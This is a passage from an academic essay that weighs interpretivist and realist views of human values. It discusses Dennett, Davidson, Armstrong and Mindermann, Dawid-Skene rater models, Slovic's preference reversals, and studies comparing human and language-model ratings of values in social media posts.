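Dennett presses this objection against Davidson, although they agree about much else. Dennett's own theory begins with prediction. An observer can predict what a thing will do from its physical composition or from what its parts are designed to do. The observer can also take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. This makes it easy to predict that someone will duck when a brick comes towards her, which would be hopeless to predict by tracing light into her eyes and signals through her nerves.

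According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally, and some computers meet this condition. The predictions have to succeed, so it isn't enough that somebody enjoys describing the object this way. Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events. He says that people have become rich by selling those patterns to others, but that nobody has done so by betting on them.

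*Real Patterns* argues that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Dennett illustrates this with several frames of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If most of the dots form alternating black and white bars, a shorter description gives the rule for the bars and then lists the exceptions. If there are too many exceptions, this description is no shorter than the full list.

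Dennett applies the idea to agents using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange perhaps ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict the computer's next state by calculating every cell. She could also treat it as a chess player and work out the best move, which is much faster but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Dennett holds that attributing beliefs and desires to people saves effort in the same way, and that it works in both cases because there is order in the behaviour.

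Two observers may find different patterns in the same person. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions, from whether she will order steak or lobster to whether she will take her own life. Each is right often enough to win bets over the long run, and each dismisses his failures as noise. Dennett thinks that in such a case there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation true and the other false. In his view, the choice between them is "up to the observer", who makes it on practical grounds.

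This is the closest either philosopher comes to saying that an observer's interpretation helps constitute someone's values, but neither goes that far. Brown chooses which pattern to use, but the pattern was in Ella's behaviour before he met her. An interpretation can also be plainly wrong, for instance if its defender has to keep inventing far-fetched beliefs for Ella to explain behaviour that doesn't fit it. A rater who gives a stranger's post 5 for humility has not yet found any pattern in the stranger's life.

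Dennett has rejected the more relativist view. *Interpretivism*, an article on theories of this kind, reports that he used the name "interpretationism" only for a position he didn't hold, on which asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether she has style or would make a good wife. On that position, the answer could well differ from judge to judge.

### What behaviour leaves open

A result from research on machine learning shows how much any interpreter has to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a program that observes a person and tries to infer what she wants. They represent her with three mathematical objects:

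- Her *policy*, π, gives what she does in every possible situation.
- Her *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much she wants it.
- Her *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all her biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with her behaviour, described by the policy π, if p(R) = π. The program observes only π and has to infer p and R. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, so π alone cannot rule out any reward function.

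Suppose the post's author sees a healthy-looking stranger park in a disabled space, and she says nothing. The table gives two opposite accounts of what she wanted.

| Action | R | −R |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 1 | −1 |
| Scold the stranger | 0 | 0 |

If she is a perfect maximiser of R, she says nothing because silence has the higher reward, 1. If she is a perfect minimiser of −R, she also says nothing, because silence then has the lower reward, −1. On the second account she wants silence less than she wants to scold, and reliably does whatever she wants least. The same holds in every situation, since reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third account, on which she wants nothing and her planner would produce this behaviour whatever her reward function was.

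Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the program knows her policy perfectly. Asking her doesn't help either, if her policy includes what she says. A perfect minimiser of −R would say that she cares about the dignity of disabled people, because that is the answer she least wants to give.

If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the reversed account, though it may seem absurdly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description, and argue that two extra minus signs add almost nothing to that length. They also argue that some absurd accounts are simpler than the sensible one, which has to specify human biases in detail. They admit that this depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and that nobody has settled what counts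 as one.

They conclude that the program needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about a person's rationality or reward function that observation alone can't supply. They also point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

The principle of charity looks like one of them. Davidson holds that an explanation of an action has to show that it was reasonable given what the person wanted and believed. The reversed account, on which a woman always does what she wants least, would violate this requirement. It also implies that she hates health, friendship and nearly everything else that her interpreters value.

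The result doesn't show that her interpreters help constitute what she wants. Rossi distinguishes claims that the evidence fails to settle from claims that also have no fact to make them true or false, and Armstrong and Mindermann have shown only that behaviour fails to settle what someone wants. They describe the "true" planner and reward function as something the program can't identify. A realist can add that the workings of her brain make one account correct. An interpretationist can answer that charity is part of the concept of wanting, so the reversed account was never a serious candidate. The mathematics is compatible with both positions, but it counts heavily against the idea that values can be inferred from behaviour without interpreting it.

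### Self-interpretation

The post's author doesn't usually learn what she wants by observing herself and comparing reward functions. In his essay "Self-Interpreting Animals", Taylor develops the view that people's self-interpretations partly constitute what they feel.

His argument starts with emotions. To feel an emotion is to experience a situation as mattering in a certain way. Even a rabbit can presumably feel fear, which is experiencing something as dangerous. But to feel shame, a person must experience something about herself as shameful, and that requires some sense of her own dignity and of how she ought to live.

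Suppose the author has always kept quiet about other people's behaviour, thought of this as timidity and felt ashamed of it. Then she comes to see it as humility. She stops feeling ashamed, begins to think less of people who rush to judge, and reproaches herself when she does the same. For Taylor, her new understanding is part of what she now feels and values, not just a new label for an unchanged feeling.

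A realist might say that the new understanding only caused the change, just as praise from her parents might have made her generous. That reply isn't very convincing for shame, because it is hard to say what would be left of shame in someone who saw nothing shameful about herself. It is more convincing for values that people seldom put into words, since a father, for example, may care deeply about his children without ever describing himself as caring.

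The author may also actually be timid and call it humility because that is more flattering. Since Taylor allows for such mistakes, the author's interpretation of herself can be only part of what makes it true that she values humility. Of these theories, Taylor's best supports the claim that an interpretation helps constitute a held value, but the interpretation must be the author's own, not that of a stranger who reads her post.

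### Whether an actual reader is needed

For Davidson and Dennett, whether a person has a value depends on whether someone *could* interpret them as having it. A woman who lives alone and posts nothing can value humility, provided that a good enough interpreter would find it in her, just as sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if nobody ever opens the jar. The response-dependent account of what texts express also depends on how interpreters would respond.

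The interpreters in both theories also know far more than a rater does. The radical interpreter knows the speaker's preferences among a vast number of sentences and what caused them. Brown and Jones have long records of successful predictions about Ella. Epstein and colleagues' raters judged only single posts. On either theory, a rater's opinion about the author would be a hypothesis that could be false.

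Davidson makes a related point about concepts such as "courageous" and "kind". A person's criteria for a concept determine what falls under it, whatever verdict she reaches on a particular occasion. A rater can therefore misjudge the author's humility even by the rater's own standards.

An interpretationist could give actual readers a role again by making held values relative to them, so that the author values humility relative to one reader but not another. But she would then gain new values whenever a reader with unusual standards came across her posts, and her values could change overnight because a stranger changed his mind. People use their values to make plans and to judge their own past conduct, and it is difficult to see how such values could guide anyone.

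### The circularity objection

An interpreter has beliefs and values too. If a person's values consist in what an interpreter would attribute to her, and the interpreter's values consist in what another interpreter would attribute to him, the explanation never seems to reach anyone who has a mind independently of being interpreted.

Davidson can reply that he never promised to explain minds in non-mental terms. His evidence already includes one attitude, preferring one sentence to be true rather than another, and he uses it to show how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another. A circular explanation of this kind can be informative. Nobody can explain buying without mentioning selling, but we can still learn about both by explaining them together.

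The reply answers the objection but somewhat weakens the constitutive claim. If belief, desire and interpretation merely fit together, perhaps the author has her values first and they make her interpretable, as with the perfect thermometer.

Dennett has a different way to avoid the circularity. His definition of a real pattern mentions only data and the length of descriptions, so it doesn't presuppose a mind that finds the pattern. He still has to explain what it is to behave rationally, and according to *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, he assigns that task to a new "intentional-system theory". If that theory succeeds, the definition is no longer circular, but it also no longer refers to an observer, so it doesn't imply that anyone's interpretation helps make a value what it is.

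A last reply is that interpreters come in communities, with no first member whose mind the others have to explain. Davidson argues that only a creature that communicates with others can have the concept of being mistaken, and that thought requires that concept. If so, the author could not have had beliefs or values without other people. She would then depend on actual interpreters, but these would be the people with whom she learned to talk and think, not those who later rate her posts.

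## The realist view that the value is there before anyone reads it

Realists hold that a person's values affect what she says and does before anyone interprets them, and that interpretation is only a way of finding out about them. Realists can therefore explain simply what it is to measure a value and what has gone wrong when two measurements disagree.

### Measurement as cause and effect

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, give such an account for psychological tests. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if it meets two conditions:

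1. The attribute exists.
2. Differences in the attribute cause differences in the results.

Bathroom scales meet both conditions, because people have weight and a heavier person presses the spring down further. Scales that always read two kilos too high still measure weight. A tape measure doesn't measure weight, even though tall people tend to be heavier. Borsboom and colleagues object to theories of validity that rely on correlation, because a score can go up and down with an attribute that has no effect on it.

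The first condition makes it possible for a test to fail. If "humility" simply meant whatever a humility questionnaire scores, every such questionnaire would be valid for its own score. The second condition is awkward for interpretivists, because a reading that helps make a value what it is can't simply be an effect of that value.

### Schwartz's questionnaires as measurement

When a respondent to Schwartz's European survey says that the portrait of a modest person is very much like her, a realist traces her answer to a value she already held. She cares about not putting herself forward, so over the years she has let others take credit and has felt ashamed when she boasted. She recognises herself in the portrait because it reminds her of this. Her answer depends on how she interprets herself, but in this case her interpretation conveys the value, much as the mercury in a thermometer registers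 the heat.

Other things affect her answer too. Some respondents choose high scores for every portrait, and some want to look good. Humility is especially hard to measure because a humble woman may hesitate to claim that she is humble. Greater humility would then lower her humility score, and the two conditions as worded allow this. A researcher therefore needs to know how the value affects the answer as well as whether it does. Borsboom and colleagues likewise conclude that validation research should study the processes by which an attribute affects test scores, not the attribute's relations to other attributes.

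By that standard, Schwartz's best-known evidence is less useful, because it concerns how values relate to one another. Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. They used multidimensional scaling, which turns correlations into a map. Two values lie close together on the map if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly, and far apart if they don't. The analyses distinguished the 19 values and largely reproduced the predicted order around the circle.

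If respondents simply made up their answers, it would be hard to explain why those answers form the same circle in so many places. However, part of the pattern might come from the meanings of the words. Anyone who speaks the language knows that respecting customs and obeying rules go together, and may rate the two alike to seem consistent. The map can't be used to distinguish people who have these values from people who only understand how the values are related.

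The stability of values over time also supports the realist view. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites several reviews for the view that values are relatively stable. A respondent who invented her answers would be unlikely to give similar ones a year later. She might, though, if she had a settled but flattering picture of herself, so stable answers alone don't show that the value causes them.

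A pattern that these surveys find across people may also be absent, or reversed, within each person. The fastest typists often make the fewest mistakes because they are the most skilled, yet any one of them will make more mistakes if she speeds up. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that test models make consistent sense only if the latent variable, the unobserved attribute that researchers infer from test scores, is real. But they also argue that when a model describes differences between people, its causal claim doesn't extend to the individual.

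This supports realists about held values, but it also limits what they can claim. Schwartz treats humility in his surveys as something real that differs from person to person. The surveys don't show that humility guides the choices of the woman who wrote the disabilities post, or what she would do if she came to care about humility more. To show either, a researcher would have to follow her over time, or at least model what happens within one person.

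### Texts as evidence of an author's values

A text can be evidence of its author's values if those values affected what she wrote. Ye and colleagues explain how they might do so with the theory of selective perception, according to which people notice what bears on their interests, needs and values. When a city plans a park, someone who values pleasure will talk about recreation, and someone who values economy will talk about the cost. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, works back from the text to the author in four steps:

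1. A language model divides a person's writing into short statements that each show one thing the person noticed or cared about, such as having handed found money to a police officer.
2. A second model, which Ye and colleagues trained for the task, estimates whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value.
3. If the statement is relevant and takes a side, its score is the probability that it supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give a score of 0.85.
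4. The author's score for the value is the average over all the scored statements.

In the third step, a post that mocks tradition counts against tradition, because the aim is to find out what its author cares about. Epstein and colleagues instead rated what a post expresses, so they counted such a post as expressing tradition.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on 791 blogs. They report that 86.6 per cent of 48,888 statement scores were consistent with the overall score of the person who wrote the statement, and take this as evidence that the method is stable. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each overall score is an average of the same statements, which guarantees some consistency. People may also mostly write in favour of the values they mention. If everyone did so in about 87 per cent of their statements, the result would be much the same even if no author differed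 from any other. A better test would be to check whether two halves of one person's blog resemble each other more than they resemble other people's blogs.

Ye and colleagues also compared their scores with those of an older method that counts words from a dictionary of value terms. For each of the four broad groups of values, such as conservation and self-transcendence, the two methods' scores had a correlation between 0.04 and 0.09. Ye and colleagues concede that the correlations aren't strong, but count them in their method's favour because they mostly have the expected sign. That is generous, since with 791 blogs a correlation below about 0.07 is hard to distinguish from zero, and three of the four are below it. The dictionary may be the worse method, as they think, but comparing the two can't show that either measures what the bloggers value, because both start from the blogs.

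The weak results are a problem for this method, not for the idea that values affect what people write. If that idea is right, writing is evidence of values, and a better method might use it well. The idea also explains why a copywriter's post for a client is poor evidence of her values, since those values have little effect on it.

### What a realist should say about expression

Realism about the values people hold doesn't settle what a text expresses. A text can be evidence of a value without expressing it, just as footprints are evidence that someone walked by but don't express walking. A realist about expression also needs some fact that fixes what a text expresses before anyone reads it.

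The author's intention might determine which value a text expresses before anyone reads it. This would explain how a copywriter can express humility without being humble, since she only has to intend to convey it. But it can't account for the values people express unintentionally.

Shared meaning is a better candidate. English speakers have conventions about what words mean and what people do by saying them in a given setting, so a draft that nobody reads can already be a rebuke or an apology. These conventions depend on people, but they come from many earlier uses of the words rather than from anyone's reading of this post, so what the post expresses is still independent of its readers.

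This version could also meet the causal condition. An experimenter could add "so don't assume you know" to the disabilities post and see whether nearly all raters find more humility in it. If they did, something in the wording would be producing the readings. An interpretivist would expect the same result, since readers respond to words under either theory. The experiment would therefore test the instrument but not decide between the theories.

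A realist therefore does best to defend two modest claims. People's held values exist and affect what they do and write, and shared meaning partly determines what a text expresses, but not precisely enough to give an exact score. A realist who defends these claims accepts that some raters who give different scores are not making mistakes, but need not accept that raters decide what the text expresses, since that may be unsettled.

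### Estimating a hidden true label

On most questions about a post, this realist still thinks that when labels conflict, at least one of them is wrong. Fleisig and colleagues write that machine learning has long treated raters as noisy approximators of a single ground truth. Majority vote is the crudest way to do this, because it gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a better method in 1979, for patient records in which clinicians had given conflicting answers. In *STABLEVAL*, a recent method for evaluating AI systems, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) set out a model with the same three parts:

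- Each text *i* has a hidden true label, *z*ᵢ.
- Each possible label *c* has a base rate, μ(*c*), which is the share of texts for which it is the true one.
- Each rater *r* has an error table, π<sub>r</sub>(*c*, *o*), which gives the probability that the rater answers *o* when the true label is *c*.

If the raters' answers to a text are *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, then the probability that its true label is *c* is:

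P(*z*ᵢ = *c* | answers) = μ(*c*) × π₁(*c*, *y*₁) × π₂(*c*, *y*₂) × … / (the same product summed over all possible labels)

Suppose three raters say whether the disabilities post expresses humility, and half of all posts in the collection do.

| Rater | Chance of "yes" if the true label is yes | Chance of "yes" if the true label is no | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
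| Carol | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |

If the true label is yes, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Both labels have a base rate of 0.5, so the probability that the post expresses humility is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. A majority vote would have labelled the post "no", but in this model Ana's answer outweighs the other two because Ben and Carol do only slightly better than chance.

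The result depends on the base rate. If only a fifth of posts express humility, the two products, 0.2 × 0.144 and 0.8 × 0.036, are equal, and the probability falls to 0.5. In either case, the probability is how confident a researcher should be that the post expresses humility, not how much humility it expresses.

Nobody knows the error tables in advance. The usual method starts by treating the majority label of each text as its true label. If Ana says yes to 18 of the 20 posts that the majority considers humble, the first estimate of the chance that she says yes to a humble post is 0.9. The researcher uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for each text, then uses the new probabilities to recalculate the tables, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

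This procedure has a weakness that recalls the reversed account of a person who always does what she wants least. If we swap "yes" and "no" among the true labels in any solution, and swap the rows of every error table to match, the new solution fits the raters' answers exactly as well as the old one, but now the raters are nearly always wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues avoid this by starting from majority labels and from tables on which each rater is usually right. This assumption is sensible and quite close to Davidson's principle of charity. A realist who wants to find the true labels therefore has to presume that the raters are mostly right.

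The multiplication in the formula also assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose that Ben and Carol come from the same town, learned the same narrow sense of "humility" and always give the same answer. Their two noes are then one piece of evidence, and the probability rises from 0.8 to about 0.86. With more raters, this dependence can do harm. If three raters out of five use "humility" in its everyday sense and two follow Schwartz's definition, the procedure will probably treat the three as accurate and the other two as error-prone, even if the researcher wanted Schwartz's sense.

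The model also assumes that each question has a true label, so its output is not evidence that one exists. A researcher could ask people whether chocolate ice cream is nicer than vanilla, put many such questions through the same procedure, and obtain a hidden correct answer to each, along with an error table for everyone who prefers vanilla. The researcher has to decide beforehand whether such questions have correct answers.

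*STABLEVAL* assumes that every AI response has an unobserved level of correctness and that raters differ only in how they misreport it. This realism is easy to miss because Bonagiri and colleagues write that disagreement is "not noise to suppress, but signal to model", which sounds like perspectivism. They differ from Dawid and Skene in using the probabilities to give partial credit instead of choosing the most likely label, so a response with a 0.8 chance of being correct and a 0.2 chance of being incorrect earns 0.8. They average these credits to rank AI systems, aiming for a ranking that stays the same when some raters drop out.

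They also prove that, as a fixed pool of raters rates more and more items, rankings based on part of the pool will come to match those based on all of it. The proof assumes that the model is correct, which means assuming that each response has a true level of correctness. That assumption is reasonable for a factual question, such as whether an article supports a summary. But they also apply the method to judgements of which of two answers is better and of how abusive a conversation is, where an interpretivist would dispute the assumption.

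### Values that form when someone asks about them

Research on decisions raises a different challenge to the realist view. People may often form their values while answering a question, in which case there is no existing value for the question to measure.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) compares three views of values to three baseball umpires in a joke he takes from Tversky and Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, a person's values are like her body temperature, which she reports as best she can. The second calls them as they are, which corresponds to the view that she knows her values directly, as she knows her multiplication tables. The third says that pitches are nothing until he calls them, and Slovic thinks the evidence best fits this view.

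His main evidence is *preference reversal*. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance to win | Chance to lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, for 12 chips | 1/12, for 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, for 79 chips | 10/12, for 5 chips | +9 chips |

When gamblers had to choose between a safer bet and a long shot, about half took each. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent priced the long shot higher. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent did so.

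Suppose a gambler prefers the safer of two bets but values it at 9 chips and the long shot at 14. If she acts on both her preference and her prices, an experimenter can sell her the long shot for 14 chips, let her exchange it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 9. She loses 5 chips without playing either bet, and he can repeat the trades. Some people in the experiments kept to their answers and let the experimenters do this.

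Two economists, Grether and Plott, tried to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to remove them, but the reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

Slovic and others traced most of the reversals to the way people set prices. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one focus more on how much money they could win. When the prizes were things other than money, such as cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

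The effect also appears in questions that involve values more directly. One group chose between two road safety programmes, and 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a figure that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4 per cent would prefer the programme that saved more lives. In another experiment, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher price on the computer.

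Answering one question can also change the answer to the next. In three experiments, White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014) showed people two images in turn. People rated their feelings about the second image differently depending on whether they had rated the first or only looked at it. If ratings of values work the same way, scoring a post for caring may change how a rater then scores it for humility.

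A question can *cause* someone to form a preference without helping to *constitute* it, even though these results about the researcher and the instrument as observers seem to give the instrument a large part in making people's values. A woman who has never compared clean air with computers may make up her mind when a researcher asks her to. She then has a preference, which may guide what she does and which she could misreport the next day. A realist must give up the idea that she had it before the question. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, the question wasn't a valid measure of that preference, because the preference didn't exist until she was asked.

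But something must have existed already, or she would have had nothing to form the preference from. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2005) discusses this in relation to surveys that ask people what they would pay for an environmental improvement, such as protecting a wetland. On the view he sets out, people have more general, basic values and have to work out from these what a particular wetland is worth to them. If they do so quickly and about something unfamiliar, small changes in the survey's wording can easily affect their answer.

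This suggests a good reply for realists, which is that humility, tradition and care for nature are basic values and that the unstable answers concern particulars. Slovic similarly limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, careers, houses and surgery. A father already knows whether he cares about his children before he sees a questionnaire. Researchers can test the reply, because it implies that a change of wording should sway people who hold a value strongly less than people who barely hold it.

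The reply works better for basic values than for their order of importance. In the road safety experiment, people had reason to care about both lives and money under either method, but the method changed how much of one they would give up for the other. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggests that people have many goals with no common measure and may have no complete ranking of them. That would be a problem for Schwartz's theory, in which trade-offs among values guide action. A realist can be fairly confident that the post's author cares about both humility and achievement. It is less clear that there was a fact about which mattered more to her, and by how much, before she had to choose between them.

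The reply also doesn't extend to raters. Scoring a stranger's post from 0 to 6 for each of 19 values is an unfamiliar task, and many of the scores probably didn't exist until the researcher asked for them. That wouldn't make the post's humility depend on the rater, but it would make a single reading rather poor evidence of it.

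## How much readers differ and whether they see their own values in a text

One reading of a post is rather poor evidence of what the post expresses, but many readings of the same posts can show how much people differ and what they differ about. Epstein and colleagues collected 32,370 readings from 1,079 Americans, who scored posts from 0 to 6 for each of Schwartz's 19 values. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts* (2025), describes the procedure.

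### The posts and the raters

The posts came from real feeds on X. Epstein and colleagues chose 281 Americans to match the US population in age, ethnicity, gender and party. In May 2024, these participants installed a browser extension that downloaded 265,442 posts. The researchers discarded duplicates, private posts and non-English posts, then used GPT-4o to remove posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable for work. Because some values are rare in ordinary posts, they had GPT-4o score the remaining 87,446 posts for all 19 values, and looked for a post that scored at least 4 on each value for each user.

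The 5,211 posts that people rated are therefore clearer and express more values than posts in an average feed. Clearer posts should make agreement easier, but posts that express more values also give raters more to disagree about. It is hard to say whether raters would agree more or less about posts in an ordinary feed.

Each rater scored 30 posts drawn at random, and a median of six people rated each post. All the raters had completed the training and passed the screening test. Epstein and colleagues built that test from posts that people in a pilot study had found unambiguous.

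The raters began with broad groups of values and opened only the groups they thought the post expressed, so any of the 19 values in an unopened group counted as absent. This saves time, but if one rater opens a group and another doesn't, that single disagreement can make their scores differ on several values.

### Agreement between people and with language models

The table gives the average rank correlation between one rater's scores for a post and five other sets of scores for the same post.

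| Compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another rater | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus labels | 0.294 |
| The personalised model | 0.334 |

A correlation of 0.201 means two people rank the 19 values in only loosely similar orders. The figure probably understates how much people agree, because rank correlation leaves out pairs of raters who both found no values and is very sensitive to small changes when most scores are 0. If a rater gives 16 values a 0, raising one of them to 1 moves it past the other 15. Epstein and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one source of scores with another. They got similar results with Pearson correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks.

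People agreed more with the average of the other raters than with any one of them, and the correlation tended to rise with the number of raters. Averaging wouldn't help if the readings had nothing in common, so the raters shared some understanding of the posts, even though any two of them differed a good deal.

GPT-4o agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. To improve it, Epstein and colleagues *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further on examples. They took 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each, kept the 600 on which raters agreed most, and used the rounded average scores as labels. The fine-tuned model then agreed with individual raters about as well as the average of eight or more people did. This doesn't make it a better reader than a person, because it learned to imitate averages, which contain less chance error than single readings.

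The personalised model also uses a rater's answers to 25 calibration questions. Epstein and colleagues chose these questions in four steps:

1. In a separate study, 51 people scored the same 30 posts for all 19 values. This gave 570 pairs of a post and a value.
2. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the average score, which left only how far each person was above or below it.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the patterns that accounted for most of the remaining differences. One pattern might be, for instance, that people who find a lot of caring in religious posts also find a lot of tradition in them. The first 25 patterns accounted for 86 per cent of the variation.
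4. For each pattern, they picked the pair of post and value that had the greatest weight in it and turned the pair into a question.

One question is how far "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects pleasure, and another is how far it reflects excitement and novelty. A third is whether a couple breaking down when their missing cat comes home reflects excitement. These questions are useful here because sensible people answer them differently. But the analysis doesn't show that readers fall into a few types. Fifty patterns can always describe the differences among 51 people completely, and it took 25 to account for 86 per cent of those differences.

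Epstein and colleagues then trained 19 random forests, one for each value. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each forest uses the fine-tuned model's scores for a post and one person's 25 answers to predict the score that person would give. On posts the forests hadn't seen, their predictions correlated with people's actual scores at 0.334, which is 66 per cent higher than the correlation between two people's scores.

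The gain over the fine-tuned model, from 0.294 to 0.334, is a better measure of what the personal answers add. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from the larger training set, since the forests learned from 3,000 posts and the fine-tuned model from 600. Also, although the test posts were new, most of the raters had other ratings in the training data. A set of 25 answers may be almost enough to identify someone, so the model might do less well for a new rater. Still, the result suggests that some of the differences between readers are regular enough to predict.

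### The values that divided raters most

Epstein and colleagues also measured how far each rater's score was from the average of the other raters' scores. Across all 19 values, the typical distance was 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. The table shows six of these values, and its last two columns compare posts in which GPT-4o had found the value (a score of at least 4) to the other posts.

| Value | Typical distance from other raters | Average human score where GPT-4o found the value | Average human score elsewhere |
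|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| Humility | 1.62 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Dependability | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.24 |
| Preservation of nature | 0.74 | 3.08 | 0.47 |
| Dominance | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Personal security | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

People's scores were closest for personal security, but they hardly ever found this value in the posts. Even in posts that GPT-4o had picked out for it, the average score was only 0.63. Raters who nearly always answer 0 will give similar scores whether or not they have the same idea of personal security.

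Preservation of nature gives better evidence that readers agree. People scored it high in the posts where GPT-4o had found it and low elsewhere, and their scores were fairly close to one another. Realists about expression can reasonably cite it as a value that readers find in a text because it is there. Words such as "forest" and "pollution" probably make it easy to recognise.

Humility, by contrast, was the only one of the 19 values for which GPT-4o's selection made no reliable difference. People found about as much humility in the posts it picked as in the others. GPT-4o's instructions described humility as not drawing attention to oneself and being satisfied with what one has. Either it applied that description badly, or the raters had something else in mind, such as the everyday sense of the word. The second explanation would also explain some of the disagreement among the raters.

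Some raters explained their scores in writing. One post reported that an intense solar storm would reach Earth that night. One rater judged the act of posting, calling it a "great post to give others information" and finding care for other people in the decision to share the news. Another judged the event itself, writing about the beauty of the northern lights and taking the post to express humility and an appreciation of nature. Telling raters to judge only the act or only the event would presumably have brought the two interpretations closer together.

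It is less clear that an instruction would help with the footballer who thanked his fourth-grade teacher, because both raters were already judging the story and disagreed about its point. Epstein and colleagues looked for features of wording or context that generally went with disagreement and found none. They often saw that different aspects of a post stood out to different people.

### Raters' own values

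A reader's own values might affect which aspect stands out. Epstein and colleagues tested whether people who hold a value more strongly also see more of it in posts. They found this for 8 of the 19 values: self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation, achievement, dominance, resources, personal security and societal security. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, 19 tests would produce about one such result by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain all eight.

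Some of the link could come from how people use rating scales. A rater who tends to give high scores may give them both to her own values and to other people's posts. But that habit should affect every value, so it doesn't easily explain why the link appeared for only some of them.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. People may instead notice what they care about. An ambitious rater may be quicker to spot achievement that a post really does express, as the theory of selective perception would predict. A realist could then regard her as a good observer of achievement rather than a biased one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at posts in which almost nobody else finds achievement. Only a rater who projects should find it there.

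The eight values don't include caring or humility, which divided raters most, or any other self-transcendence value, so the largest disagreements must have some other source. Another possibility is that nearly everyone claims to care about family and friends, so raters differ too little in how much they value caring for the difference to predict anything.

Political differences don't account for the disagreement among raters either, although they explain a little more. Republicans were more likely than other raters to find humility, hedonism, stimulation, preservation of nature and both kinds of self-direction in a post. Age made a difference only for interpersonal conformity.

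This result shows that readings of a text depend partly on the reader. A realist can accept that, so the result settles less about texts than it may seem to. It is more interesting as evidence about people. For eight values, the raters' reports of their own values predicted how they would score posts by strangers. That would be surprising if the reports reflected nothing about the raters beyond the moment of answering. So the result, which interpretivists about texts like to cite, also gives some support to realism about the values people hold.

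### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its correlation of 0.165 is a poor guide to what current models can do. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues tested 21 runs of language models, some of them much newer than GPT-4o, on 1,000 short Russian texts. The models picked the main value in each text from Schwartz's earlier list of ten. In the 20 runs that reliably produced usable answers, they chose the reference label 68.3 per cent of the time. The most accurate model, Gemma-4-26B, chose it 85.9 per cent of the time.

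The 85.9 per cent looks like a great improvement on GPT-4o, but it partly measures how well one language model agrees with others, because the reference labels came from two other language models. Chetvergov and colleagues had both models label 43,165 texts and kept the third or so on which they chose the same value. For each value, they then selected the 100 texts with the highest scores, limiting how many could come from one source. The selected texts are therefore easy for language models to classify.

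Two people independently labelled each text, using a guide to the ten values. They chose the same value for 62.4 per cent of the texts (kappa = 0.58), so they disagreed on more than a third, even though two models had classified each one as clear. They disagreed partly because they had to choose exactly one value. Two readers may both see security and conformity in a text and differ only over which is more prominent.

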